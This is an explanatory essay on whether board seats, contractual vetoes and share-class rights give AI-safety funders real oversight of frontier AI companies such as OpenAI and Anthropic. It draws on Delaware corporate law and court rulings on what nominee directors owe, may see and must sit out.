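# Can board representation give safety advocates real oversight of a frontier AI company?

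## What a board seat is and why safety funders have wanted one

A board of directors is the small group of people with final legal authority over a company. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the biggest decisions and leave the rest to managers. Since 2017, some donors and investors who say they aim to reduce the risks of advanced AI (safety-focused funders) have tried to get people they trust onto the boards of frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models. Most of this history concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

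### What a board does

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, boards mostly direct others who manage the business, since directors usually have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year. As Anthropic explains in an introduction to its governance, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else.

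Directors decide as a group, so a lone director can't fire anyone, sign a contract or hold back a product. By default, more than half of the total number of directors must attend a meeting for it to count (a quorum), and a majority of those present decides. A company can set higher thresholds in its charter (the founding document that fixes share classes and their voting rights) or its bylaws (more detailed rules that are subordinate to the charter).

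Managers also control most of what directors see. They write the papers, choose the figures and give the presentations, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. That rule is sensible for people in part-time roles, but it lets directors supervise executives using evidence that comes mostly from those executives. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

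Shareholders normally elect directors and can remove or sue them. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty. The same duty applies to a nominee director, who owes the seat to a particular investor, funder or group (American courts often say "designated director"). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) warns investors not to think of a nominee as their representative, because the nominee must serve the corporation and all its stockholders. A funder that wins a seat can therefore pick a person whose judgment it trusts, but it doesn't control how that person votes.

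A director's duty to serve the company depends on the company's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, the ultimate aim is value for stockholders, so a director who wants to delay a profitable product for safety's sake has to argue that the delay will eventually benefit stockholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. Typically only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. If a nonprofit's purpose is safe AI, its directors can argue for a delay on safety grounds without showing that it will increase profit.

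A public benefit corporation falls between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic has been one since its early years, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. The balancing duty is weaker than it sounds, because under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy it with any informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. The affected public can't sue to enforce the duty, but shareholders can if they together own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed on a national exchange, at least $2 million of stock if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story on Anthropic's listing, gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2% of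 the shares would be worth $30 billion, so going public made such a suit far easier to bring.

Courts have barely begun to interpret the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. Delaware created this corporate form in 2013, and the first ruling on those duties came on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026). For now, the form seems to protect directors legally if they want to put safety ahead of revenue, but it does little to compel those who don't.

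### Five routes to a seat

A funder without shares can ask for a seat as a term of a grant. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, did this with OpenAI in 2017. It gave $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Open Philanthropy had no shares to vote after the grant ended.

Investors more often rely on a contract. A stockholder agreement, signed by the company and its shareholders, can require them to put an investor's choice on the board. Companies grant such rights to venture capital and private equity firms, to strategic partners, and sometimes to activist shareholders to end a fight over board elections. The right depends on the contract, which the parties can renegotiate.

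The charter can also give one class of shares the power to elect its own director. This makes the director harder to remove, because under Delaware law only that class's votes count toward removal without cause. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat of this general kind for its later investors.

On many nonprofit boards, the sitting directors choose new members and their own replacements, so a safety advocate needs their support both to join and to stay. A seat can matter a good deal when the nonprofit controls a company. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But joining the nonprofit's board doesn't automatically give someone a vote on the company's board. When the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board, it made him only a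 board observer at the company, which lets him attend meetings but not vote.

Finally, a trust can elect directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares for this purpose. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which those shares would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trustees elect these directors but don't vote on the company's business themselves.

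### The case for wanting one

The argument for a board seat starts with a guess about which organizations will matter. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few companies at the technical frontier would probably be essential to safety research, to that research's standing among other scientists, and to policy discussions if transformative AI came into view. It also thought that predicting more than ten years ahead was nearly hopeless. If a funder can't tell which research project will matter most, there is a good case for holding a position that lets it respond to events as they happen.

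Safety funders have sought board seats early partly because a young company needs money and allies, and will offer seats that it would never offer later. In the forum thread *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, one commenter described seats for major early backers as normal at that stage. A funder could not expect similar terms from a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

A board seat also gives its holder a say between votes. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). A director can ask who leads the safety team and whether it has enough staff and computing power. Since the board picks the chief executive, directors also have some influence over who does the later hiring. A director can do all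 this without winning a vote, but needs colleagues who are willing to answer awkward questions. Such willingness is more likely while a company is small and its leaders share the funder's worries, as Open Philanthropy believed OpenAI's did.

The largest benefit safety funders hope for is a vote in a crisis. Anthropic made this argument about its trust, saying that public benefit and commercial success usually align and that special governance exists for extreme events. A seat could therefore have little visible effect for years and still prove worthwhile in one week, when the board has to decide whether to release a dangerous model or keep a chief executive it no longer trusts.

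This argument is reasonable but hard to test, because a quiet decade is consistent with the seat either working or being useless. A commenter sympathetic to the OpenAI grant admitted that it is "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence", meaning how events would have differed without the director.

The drawbacks, meanwhile, may begin on the first day. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, pointed out that the $30 million grant was only about 3% of OpenAI's expected endowment. He argued that if the money was too little to matter much, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, most likely a respected safety funder's public endorsement. Readers objected that OpenAI's billion dollars existed mostly as pledges, so the cash may well have mattered, and that a company with famous founders and its pick of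 talent hardly needed an endorsement. Those objections weaken his account of OpenAI's motives more than his worry that outsiders might later take the grant as a sign that safety experts had looked at the company and approved.

The more basic doubt is that one vote among many constrains nothing by itself.

### What one, three and four votes can do on a seven-seat board

On a seven-seat board under Delaware's default rules, four directors make a quorum. A motion needs four votes to pass if six or seven directors are present, and three if four or five are.

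A single safety-minded director can't pass or block anything unless the other directors are split, but does hold a few formal powers alone. Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. A board may act without a meeting only if every member consents in writing, so a director who refuses can force the question into a meeting and argue the objection there. The director can also resign at any time and for any reason. A resignation in protest may have more influence outside the company than the director's vote had inside it, but it can only happen once.

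Three directors who agree with each other need just one ally. Suppose, for illustration, that each director outside the safety camp has a one-in-ten chance of opposing management, independently of the rest. A lone safety director, who needs three of the other six, would get them about 1.6% of the time, while a group of three, which needs one of the other four, would succeed about 34% of the time. Real directors talk to each other and tend to vote the same way, so the exact figures mean little, but the large difference between them shows why a second and third seat can be worth much more than the first.

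Three directors on a full seven-seat board can't stop business by walking out. The remaining four are still a quorum, and they now need only three votes instead of four, so the boycott makes it easier for the other side to win. If one seat is empty, three of the six directors can block action by leaving, because quorum depends on the number of seats, including empty ones, and the other three are too few. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, applied that rule to the last director left on a three-seat board, who had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a $150,000 salary. It held that he had no power to do either.

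Shortly before Anthropic's listing, its board had four seats for the trust, two for common shareholders and one for preferred shareholders, who are mostly outside investors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but because one of its seats was vacant, its appointees had only three of the six votes. Under the charter, the chief executive, who was also a director, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

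Four directors voting together can decide any ordinary question, such as whether to replace the chief executive, reject a budget, or set up a safety committee and choose its members. They can't merge the company or rewrite its charter without shareholder approval. Each director also has a duty to the company and isn't obliged to agree with the other three.

Such a majority may not be able to make its decision stick. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back four days later, after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes from this that AI companies shielded their boards from shareholders but left them exposed to employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. People the company can't easily replace can make a credible threat to leave, called an exit threat, which gives them power that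 the vote count doesn't reflect. Majorities do sometimes prevail. In a 2026 case that Mayer Brown describes, three outside directors on a five-member board removed a chief executive who had previously arranged an employee walkout and a customer boycott and seemed ready to do it again, and the court upheld their decision.

### Three tests for a seat

Counting votes therefore answers only part of the question. A board seat must pass three tests to give a safety advocate real oversight.

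A safety funder's board seat may be gone by the time it is needed. A crisis may come ten years after the grant or investment that secured the seat, and by then the contract may have lapsed, the share class may have converted into ordinary stock, or the holder may have left over a conflict of interest.

A director also needs enough information to use the seat well. One who learns about a dangerous test result only after release can't prevent the release, even with a deciding vote. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies like OpenAI are required to publish so little.

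The last test is whether the holder can change a decision, by persuasion or by votes, and whether the change lasts once executives, staff and investors react. A seat can do well on one test and badly on the others. A board observer might see every safety report but have no vote. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had enough votes to act but, by their own account, couldn't rely on what their chief executive told them.

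## Legal rights that keep a seat, and the ways a seat is lost

A safety funder can lose a board seat when its nominee leaves or when it loses the right to choose who sits there, and either can happen without the other. Under the Delaware Code, directors hold office until they resign or stockholders remove them or elect a successor, so a nominee can stay on for months after the contract granting the seat has expired. A funder can also keep its right to fill a seat while the seat is empty.

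For a funder planning ten years ahead, the legal right to a board seat matters more than who fills it, and how long that right lasts depends mostly on which document contains it.

### Five legal bases for a seat

By default, holders of a majority of a Delaware company's voting shares can remove any director without giving a reason. The remaining directors can then fill the vacancy themselves, under Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. A funder that wants to keep a seat has to get around both rules.

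| Basis of the seat | Who can remove the director | Who fills a vacancy | Does the right pass to a successor? | Who can sue to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding | Holders of most voting shares | The remaining directors | No | Nobody |
| Grant agreement with a nonprofit | The nonprofit's members, who may be the other directors | Usually the other directors | Only if the agreement allows it | The funder, for breach of contract |
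| Stockholder agreement with the company | Holders of most voting shares | The board, which may have agreed to appoint the investor's choice | Only if the agreement allows it | The investor, against the company |
| Voting agreement among stockholders | Holders of most voting shares, though the signers may have agreed not to | The remaining directors, until the signers vote | Only if the agreement allows it | Any signer, against the others |
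| Share class in the charter | That class, or all voting stockholders if there is cause | Directors whom that class elected, or the class itself | Yes, with the shares | Any stockholder or director |

An informal understanding does not change the default rules. A founder may sincerely promise an early backer a permanent seat, but the backer has nothing to enforce if the founder changes their mind or loses control. Any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a seat. That helps if someone broke the election rules, but not if the backer's only complaint is a broken promise.

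A grant agreement at least gives the funder a contract, but its nominee still depends on the other directors' goodwill if the directors are the nonprofit's only members (roughly the equivalent of stockholders). Putting the seat in the nonprofit's charter may not help much either. The Delaware Code section *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* lets a majority of a nonprofit's governing body amend the charter unless the charter also requires members to approve. In practice, the funder's leverage is its ability to withhold the next payment, which ends once it has made the last one.

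A funder with enough bargaining power could get a more secure seat. Delaware also applies its rules on classes of stock to nonprofit memberships, and a nonprofit's charter can require a particular class of members to approve any amendment. A nonprofit could therefore create a class whose only member is the funder, and let that class elect one director and block changes to the clause that created it. On paper, this would be about as hard to undo as a share class in a company.

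In a stockholder agreement, the company itself takes on obligations, such as nominating the investor's candidate at every election. In a voting agreement, stockholders agree in writing how they will vote their shares. The agreement covers only the signers' votes. Signers may hold nearly all the votes in a private company, but people who buy shares after a listing haven't signed the agreement. Signers can make the arrangement firmer by moving their shares into a voting trust, whose trustee votes them for as long as the trust agreement provides. A proxy, which authorizes someone else to vote one's shares, is weaker because it lapses after three years unless its terms set a longer period.

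A share class's right to elect its own director is the most durable of the five. Other stockholders can't vote the director out without cause. A court can remove the director, but only after a felony conviction or a judgment of disloyalty connected with the job, and only if removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. If the class has just one director and that person leaves, the class can elect another. Unless the charter forbids written consent, the class can do this without a meeting, so a funder that holds most of the class could fill the seat in a day. If the funder sells or gives away the shares, the right goes with them.

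The class also has some protection against losing its right. A charter amendment needs a board resolution and then, in most cases, a majority of the outstanding voting stock. If the amendment would harm one class's powers, that class must also approve it in a separate vote. The charter can require a larger class vote, such as two thirds, and lowering that requirement then takes the same two-thirds vote.

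This protection can fail early funders. Companies usually issue a new series of preferred stock in each funding round, and the series together form a class. If an amendment takes a board seat from the first series alone, that series votes on it separately. But if it takes seats from all the preferred stock, every series votes together, and later investors who put in far more money can outvote the early funder.

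### The Moelis dispute over contracts that bind a board

Many investors hold their seats under contracts with the company, and a 2024 ruling cast doubt on many of the terms in those contracts. The case concerned a 2014 stockholder agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, Ken Moelis, which required the board to get his consent for 18 kinds of decision. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control*, these included borrowing more than $20 million, issuing stock and setting the annual budget. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued, arguing that the agreement had taken away the board's power to manage the company.

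In February 2024 J. Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, agreed with most of this. *Chancery invalidates stockholder agreement that tied board's hands* (Sherry, 2024) reports that he struck down terms that made the board recommend the founder's candidates to stockholders and replace a departing one with another of the founder's choosing, along with a limit on enlarging the board. Such terms turn a right to propose a director into a lasting seat.

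Laster reasoned that Delaware law puts the board in charge unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and a private contract is neither. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) pointed out that most or all of the founder's terms would have been valid in the charter. An investor could therefore have obtained those terms by getting stockholders to approve them as charter provisions.

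Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to its corporate law, effective August 1, 2024. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, explained that the aim was largely to remove the suspicion that such agreements were invalid on their face. Under Delaware Code's *Powers*, a company can now contract with current or prospective stockholders to:

- refrain from actions that the contract specifies;
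- get the approval of particular people or bodies before it acts;
- ensure that the company, its directors or others take particular actions.

The company must get something in return for what it promises in the contract, but its board decides how much is enough. A contract term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's charter, or if it would be illegal even in a charter. A later charter amendment might make a term unenforceable, so a funder would be wise to get a veto over such amendments too.

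The section sets no minimum shareholding, so a safety funder with a very small stake could in principle hold strong rights under it if the company were willing to grant them. It does not cover a donor who owns no shares and has no plan to buy any, so the change does not strengthen a plain grant agreement.

Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the section covers contracts companies signed before it took effect. It exempted lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis appeal went ahead under the old law. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, and the founder got the vetoes back.

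The reversal depended on whether the terms were void or voidable. A void act has no legal effect and can never be made valid. A voidable act stands until someone challenges it successfully, and a challenger who waits too long loses. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the justices treated the terms as voidable because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. The pension fund had sued nine years after the agreement became public, six years after the comparable legal deadline, and had no good excuse for the delay. The court did not decide whether Laster had been right that the terms broke the law.

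The same deadline soon settled another case, the Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026). A stockholder had waited a little over three years to challenge vetoes that the company's earlier owners had secured when it listed. The stockholder conceded that, after *Moelis*, the challenge to the contract's wording came too late. The stockholder also challenged the vetoes as applied, meaning as actually used, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had used one.

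The result mostly favors safety funders. Other shareholders now have little chance of invalidating a properly drafted board seat contract just because it limits the board's power. They could still object to how the funder uses its rights. A funder could hold a veto for eight years without using it, then face its first serious lawsuit as soon as it blocks a major product.

### How seats usually end

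Some rights expire because the contract runs for a set number of years or ends with the grant. The director's term is often shorter. Stockholders normally elect directors every year, though a company can stagger its board so that each director serves three years. On a staggered board, stockholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter allows removal without cause. That protects a nominee for up to three years, which helps in a dispute but does little for a funder worried about the next decade.

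#### Falling below an ownership threshold

Investors' rights to a board seat often last only while they own a minimum share of the company. An investor can fall below that minimum without selling any shares, because the company issues new ones each time it raises money. Suppose a funder owns 10%, needs at least 5% to keep its seat, and each funding round reduces existing owners' percentages by a fifth. Its stake falls to 8% after one round, 6.4% after two, 5.12% after three and about 4.1% after four, when it loses the seat.

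It could stay at 10% by buying a tenth of every new issue, which is 2% of the company each time. That costs $20 million if the company is worth $1 billion after the round, and $2 billion if it is worth $100 billion. Buying only enough to stay at 5% in the fourth round would still cost about $900 million at the higher valuation. A venture capital fund can raise this money from investors who expect a profit, but a foundation would have to take it from its other giving.

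Better drafting solves much of this problem. If the threshold is a number of shares, such as half of those the funder first bought, issuing new shares can't trigger it, and the funder loses the seat only by selling. A company will probably resist, because it could end up with a director chosen by someone who owns a fraction of 1%, but an early funder may have the bargaining power to insist.

Thresholds can also prolong a shareholder's influence. When Goosehead Insurance listed in 2018, its founders and other early owners kept the right to choose nominees for a majority of board seats as long as they held at least 10% of the stock. They later sold enough shares to lose their voting majority but still kept that right (Laster, 2026, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*). They controlled the company at the start and wrote the terms themselves, which an outside funder of a frontier AI company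 is unlikely to be able to do.

A minority holder with no special right may still be able to elect a director if the charter allows cumulative voting. Each stockholder gets as many votes per share as there are open seats and can put them all on one candidate. If all seven seats on a board are open, a little over 12.5% of the shares guarantees a seat. If the board is staggered and only two seats are open, it takes just over a third. The funder's 10% wouldn't guarantee a seat in either case.

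A company can also have a lawful reason to keep a particular investor's nominee off its board. In eBay v. Newmark, a 2010 case that the lawyers Dearlove and Barrett discuss, the court accepted that a company may want to stop a competitor with a minority stake from placing a director by itself, since confidential information could reach the competitor. A safety funder that also backs a rival AI company could face the same argument.

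#### New rounds and bigger boards

A large new investor usually wants to rewrite the existing agreements before it invests. These agreements commonly let a stated majority of investors make amendments that bind all of them, so a funder with a small stake can lose its board seat even if it objects. A clause that requires the funder's consent to any change to its seat would prevent this. But a funder that uses the clause to hold up financing the company needs will lose support on the board, and it may decide that giving up the seat does less harm.

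The funder can't count on its own nominee to defend the seat. In Guilbeau v. Footprint, a 2026 case that Mayer Brown describes, preferred stockholders had a contractual right to name a director. They alleged that this director joined the rest of the board in approving a series of changes that reduced and finally eliminated their special rights. The court dismissed their claim that the agreement required the director to vote against such changes. A class vote or a contractual veto protects the seat better, because the funder can use it directly.

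Enlarging the board weakens a seat without removing it. Three safety-minded directors are a majority of five, but if the board grows to seven, they need a fourth vote, and by default the directors already in office fill the new seats. The bylaws normally set the number of directors. A funder can ask for a veto over any increase, or for the number to be set in the charter, so that changing it requires a charter amendment. Delaware also allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, which would let a company add seats without weakening the funder's nominee as much.

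#### Listing on a stock exchange

Preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company lists. The preferred class then has no shares left, so its right to elect a director ends. Most investors accept this willingly because a listing lets them sell at a market price and they have less need to watch the company closely. The timing is bad for a safety funder because it loses its seat as the company takes on many new owners, most of whom bought shares to make money.

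Investors often agree to convert their preferred stock when a company goes public, but the law doesn't require it. The early owners of BRP and Goosehead signed new agreements around the time of their listings and kept extensive rights. Which rights survive depends on who has bargaining power in the months before the listing, and a funder whose preferred stock converts automatically has little.

A stock listing can also limit a right that survives it. Ken Moelis's agreement let him, as founder, place his chosen directors on board committees, but he waived that power to comply with stock exchange rules for companies without a controlling owner. A safety funder might likewise have to give up a right to put its nominee on a particular committee.

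Some charters let the company buy back a class of shares when a specified event occurs. The Delaware Code permits this as long as some other shares with full voting rights remain. A funder should check for such a clause before relying on a class of shares for its board seat.

#### Resignation

A nominee can leave for reasons unrelated to the funder's contract, such as a new job or a conflict of interest. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, for example. If the funder has no right to name a replacement, the remaining directors choose one and the funder loses the seat.

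A director who resigns with effect from a later date, rather than immediately, can normally vote on who fills the seat. This is only one vote, so it helps most on a divided board. A funder does much better with a written right to name each successor, which it can use whether its nominee resigns, dies or takes a job at a competitor.

### Vetoes over listed decisions

Investors often ask for protective provisions, which list decisions the company can't take without their consent. Goosehead's original list included mergers, asset deals worth more than 15% of the company's total assets, and most share issues above $50 million. The company also needed consent to amend its charter or bylaws, change the size of its board, enter a significantly different line of business, or hire or fire its top executives.

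A veto can give a funder more power over listed decisions than a board seat does, because the funder can block them alone. The funder also keeps the veto when its nominee resigns.

The veto holder is also freer than a director, because a stockholder that doesn't control the company can generally pursue its own aims. For that reason, Mayer Brown advises that, now that section 122(18) is in place, investors are typically better off holding vetoes themselves than giving them to their directors. A foundation could refuse consent because it thinks a plan is dangerous, without showing that the refusal would make stockholders richer. It would still have to act in good faith, and courts can step in when someone uses a contractual right maliciously and for no reason connected with the contract's purpose. The agreement should therefore name safety as a purpose of the veto.

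The usual lists deal with money and control, however, and a company can release a dangerous AI model without merging, borrowing or issuing shares. A safety funder would need to negotiate its own list, which might cover releasing a model that has failed a specified test, weakening the company's safety policy, or closing its safety committee. Section 122(18) looks broad enough to allow such terms. They would be harder to draft than a $20 million debt limit, because the two sides would have to agree on which tests count, who runs them and what happens when a new kind of model makes them obsolete.

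Boards also try to keep a way around vetoes. When a Goosehead shareholder sued, the company settled by narrowing the list of vetoes and adding a fiduciary out. This exception lets the board act without the founders' consent if it reasonably determines that its duties require it, usually after giving them notice and a hearing. The founders can challenge that decision in court. BRP agreed to an exception that requires its independent directors to decide unanimously and in good faith. Under either kind of clause, an AI company's directors could override a safety funder in the kind of emergency for which it wanted the veto, though they would have to explain themselves first.

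Section 122(18) leaves remedies to ordinary contract law, but damages do little for a safety funder once a model is in public use. To enforce a veto in time, the funder needs a court order before the release, so it must know the release is coming. A veto does not give it a place in the meetings where managers discuss release plans.

A modest veto may therefore be most valuable as protection for a seat. A funder that can block changes to the board's size, the charter and its own agreement can prevent several of the ways companies take seats away. It should still check when its rights expire. Goosehead's vetoes and board rights both last only while the early owners hold 10% of the stock, and Morris James (2024) reports the same threshold for the vetoes at BRP. The safety funder in the dilution example would have fallen below 10% in the first round.

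## Court rulings on what a nominee director owes, may see and must sit out

Even a director with a secure seat is bound by rules that the funder didn't write. Delaware judges have developed these rules mostly in venture capital disputes. Typically, a fund invests in a young company, puts one of its partners on the board, and later wants something different from what the other shareholders want. A safety-focused funder has different aims, but its nominee is in much the same legal position.

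### Loyalty to the company and to the funder

The leading case concerns Trados, a translation software company that took venture capital from 2000 onward. The venture funds had directors on its seven-member board and held preferred stock, which by 2005 entitled them to the first $57.9 million from any sale. Revenue kept growing, but the funds no longer expected much from the investment. One partner told his colleagues that their fund owned too little of Trados to earn a meaningful return. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Managers got $7.8 million under a bonus plan the board had adopted to reward them for completing a sale, preferred stockholders got $52.2 million, and common stockholders got nothing.

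A common stockholder sued, and Laster (2013) found in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* that six of the seven directors had a conflict of interest. Two were executives who profited personally from the sale. Three were dual fiduciaries, venture capitalists who owed duties to their funds as well as to the company. Quoting an older Delaware Supreme Court decision, Laster wrote that there is "no dilution" of the duty of loyalty when a director serves two bodies. The director has a conflict only if the two bodies want different outcomes.

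Because of the conflict, the judge examined the sale more closely. Delaware courts normally apply the business judgment rule and uphold any decision that informed, unconflicted directors could rationally have made. When most of the board has a conflict, the directors may instead have to prove that the deal was entirely fair in both process and price. The Trados directors had run an unfair process, and Laster didn't believe some of their testimony. They still won, because he found that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so it was fair for its holders to receive nothing.

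Laster also rejected some scholars' theory that a board elected by preferred stockholders may favor them over everyone else. A safety funder that won four seats out of seven would therefore have no more right to its directors' loyalty than a funder with one. But he was just as firm that directors may act in good faith for the stockholders' long-term benefit even when they know most stockholders disagree. That gives a safety director some protection against investors who want a model released this quarter, provided the director believes that waiting will benefit stockholders in the long term.

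Pointing to a fund's motives isn't enough to win a case. Authentix, a company controlled by the private equity firm Carlyle, was sold to Blue Water Energy in 2017 for $77.5 million plus a possible $27.5 million later. Hogan Lovells' *Manti v. Carlyle* recounts that another bidder had offered $85 million plus a possible $30 million, and that a minority stockholder's representative on the board had urged the board to wait a year. Minority stockholders then sued Carlyle and several directors. According to *Del. Chancery Confirms High Bar to Prove Liquidity-Driven Conflict of a Controller* (2025), they claimed that Carlyle and its board representatives had a conflict of interest because they were under pressure to sell and close out the fund that had invested in Authentix.

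The court let that claim go to trial in 2022 and rejected it in January 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Controller Lacked Liquidity-Based Conflict* (2025), the judge found that Carlyle's interests in the sale matched the minority's, so the business judgment rule applied. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment that November in a one-page order, *Manti Holdings, LLC v. The Carlyle Group Inc.* (Valihura, 2025). Judges evidently look for proof that the fund gained at the other stockholders' expense. We can't tell from Trados or Authentix how they would treat a foundation that holds the same kind of shares as everyone else but has a different mission.

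A 2026 case more closely resembles a safety funder's situation. Porsche put $2.9 million into Zync, a startup that made in-car entertainment software. It got 5% of the equity, a seat on the three-person board, and a rule that Zync needed the Porsche director's approval to issue new securities. Porsche gave the seat to an employee. According to Zync's complaint, he wouldn't approve anything without permission from his superiors. He voted down a $10 million funding round after months of delay, let a second deal lapse, and pressed for a confidential draft contract with Mercedes so that he could pass it to them. Zync ran out of money and shut down.

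Laster (2026), in *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A*, refused to dismiss the claims, including those against Porsche's director, despite the contractual veto. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so Zync hasn't yet proved its allegations. Still, a foundation employee who told an AI company's board that she had to check with her office before each vote would look a lot like Porsche's director.

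The funder can be liable too. Mayer Brown warns that an investor who tells its nominee to do something it knows will harm the company may be aiding and abetting a breach of duty, and that a contract clause excusing the investor may be void. A Delaware charter can shield the nominee from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

Funders and nominees may still talk. The outside directors of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, removed its chief executive. Some of them had consulted his sisters, who had appointed them, and had taken the sisters' concerns into account. The court held that the directors weren't the sisters' agents. They had joined the board over several years, had no unified agenda, and had tried to work with the chief executive first. So a foundation can send its nominee research, argue with her and tell her what it hopes she'll do. But she has to make up her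 own mind, and a record of occasionally voting against the foundation's wishes would help her prove that she does.

Courts in Britain and other Commonwealth countries start from the same principle but leave more room for agreement. In English law, a nominee may consider the appointer's wishes as long as the nominee honestly believes the decision also serves the company. New Zealand's Companies Act goes further, allowing a joint venture company's constitution to let a director act in one shareholder's interests even where the company's differ. This latitude doesn't excuse a nominee who stands by while the appointer harms the company. In Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer (1958), a cooperative cut off cloth supplies to its textile subsidiary while its three nominees on the board did nothing, and the House of Lords ordered the cooperative to buy out the minority shareholders.

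#### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit's directors owe loyalty to the charity's mission. If that mission is safe AI, a safety funder and its nominee's charity will usually have the same aims, and the Trados problem mostly goes away. It can return when the two compete for donors or staff, or when the funder wants to use what its nominee learns to help another grantee. Directors are among the few people who can sue when fellow directors betray the mission, so a safety director has a legal remedy that the funder usually lacks.

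In a public benefit corporation, the director may weigh safety directly against profit. Under Delaware's statute, striking that balance badly doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. This protects a director who gives safety almost no weight as much as one who gives it a great deal. Only stockholders above the statute's ownership minimum can sue over the balance. Once the company lists, a foundation could buy enough shares to qualify, but a grantmaker with no shares can't bring that suit, and a board seat alone doesn't allow its nominee to bring it either.

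### When a conflict keeps a director out

No Delaware statute requires a director with a conflict to recuse herself, meaning to stay out of a discussion or vote. Directors mostly do so because of the consequences of staying. Delaware rewrote its rules on conflicted transactions in 2025. Mayer Brown explains that directors are now generally protected from lawsuits over such a deal if a majority of either the disinterested directors or the disinterested stockholders approve it, or if it is fair to the company. A conflicted director who abstains generally can't be liable for a wrongful approval unless she helped negotiate the deal or promoted it. Lawyers therefore tend to advise recusal, and a company's own conflict policy may require it.

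The 2025 rules treat a director as conflicted when the board considers a transaction with an entity in which she has a financial interest, or which she serves as a director, officer, partner or manager. Older case law also covers personal benefits that the other stockholders don't share, and loyalty to someone else with a stake in the outcome. The benefit has to matter to that particular director. In the Trados case, the chief executive's payments plainly met that test, at between 23% and 47% of his net worth.

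The 2025 list doesn't include ordinary employees, but that may not protect a foundation much. In the Zync case, Laster treated Porsche's employee as a dual fiduciary because of his job.

#### A funder's employee on an AI company's board

Suppose a foundation's program officer sits on an AI company's board, and the foundation also funds a rival lab and a group that campaigns against the company. How much she has to sit out depends on what the board is discussing.

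- **A grant or contract between the company and her foundation.** She has an obvious conflict and should leave.
- **A merger or partnership with the rival.** If the foundation owns shares in the rival, the conflict is just as plain. If it has only made grants, it stands to gain no money, but her job may include helping the rival succeed, and her colleagues could reasonably ask her to step out.
- **How to respond to the campaign group.** Her employer is paying the other side. The company's lawyers would not want her to see their advice, and they would have a point.
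- **Whether to release a new model.** The foundation isn't a party to anything here. A delay might help the rival a little, but so might a great many ordinary business decisions, and grants alone seem a weak reason to exclude her.

The same problem is harder when a director has relatives at a competitor. A brother who draws a salary there stands to gain or lose little from one product launch, but a husband who founded the competitor and holds most of his fortune in its stock has a stake in nearly every decision the board makes about products, prices or hiring. To recuse herself properly, the founder's wife would have to miss most of each board meeting, so resigning would be simpler.

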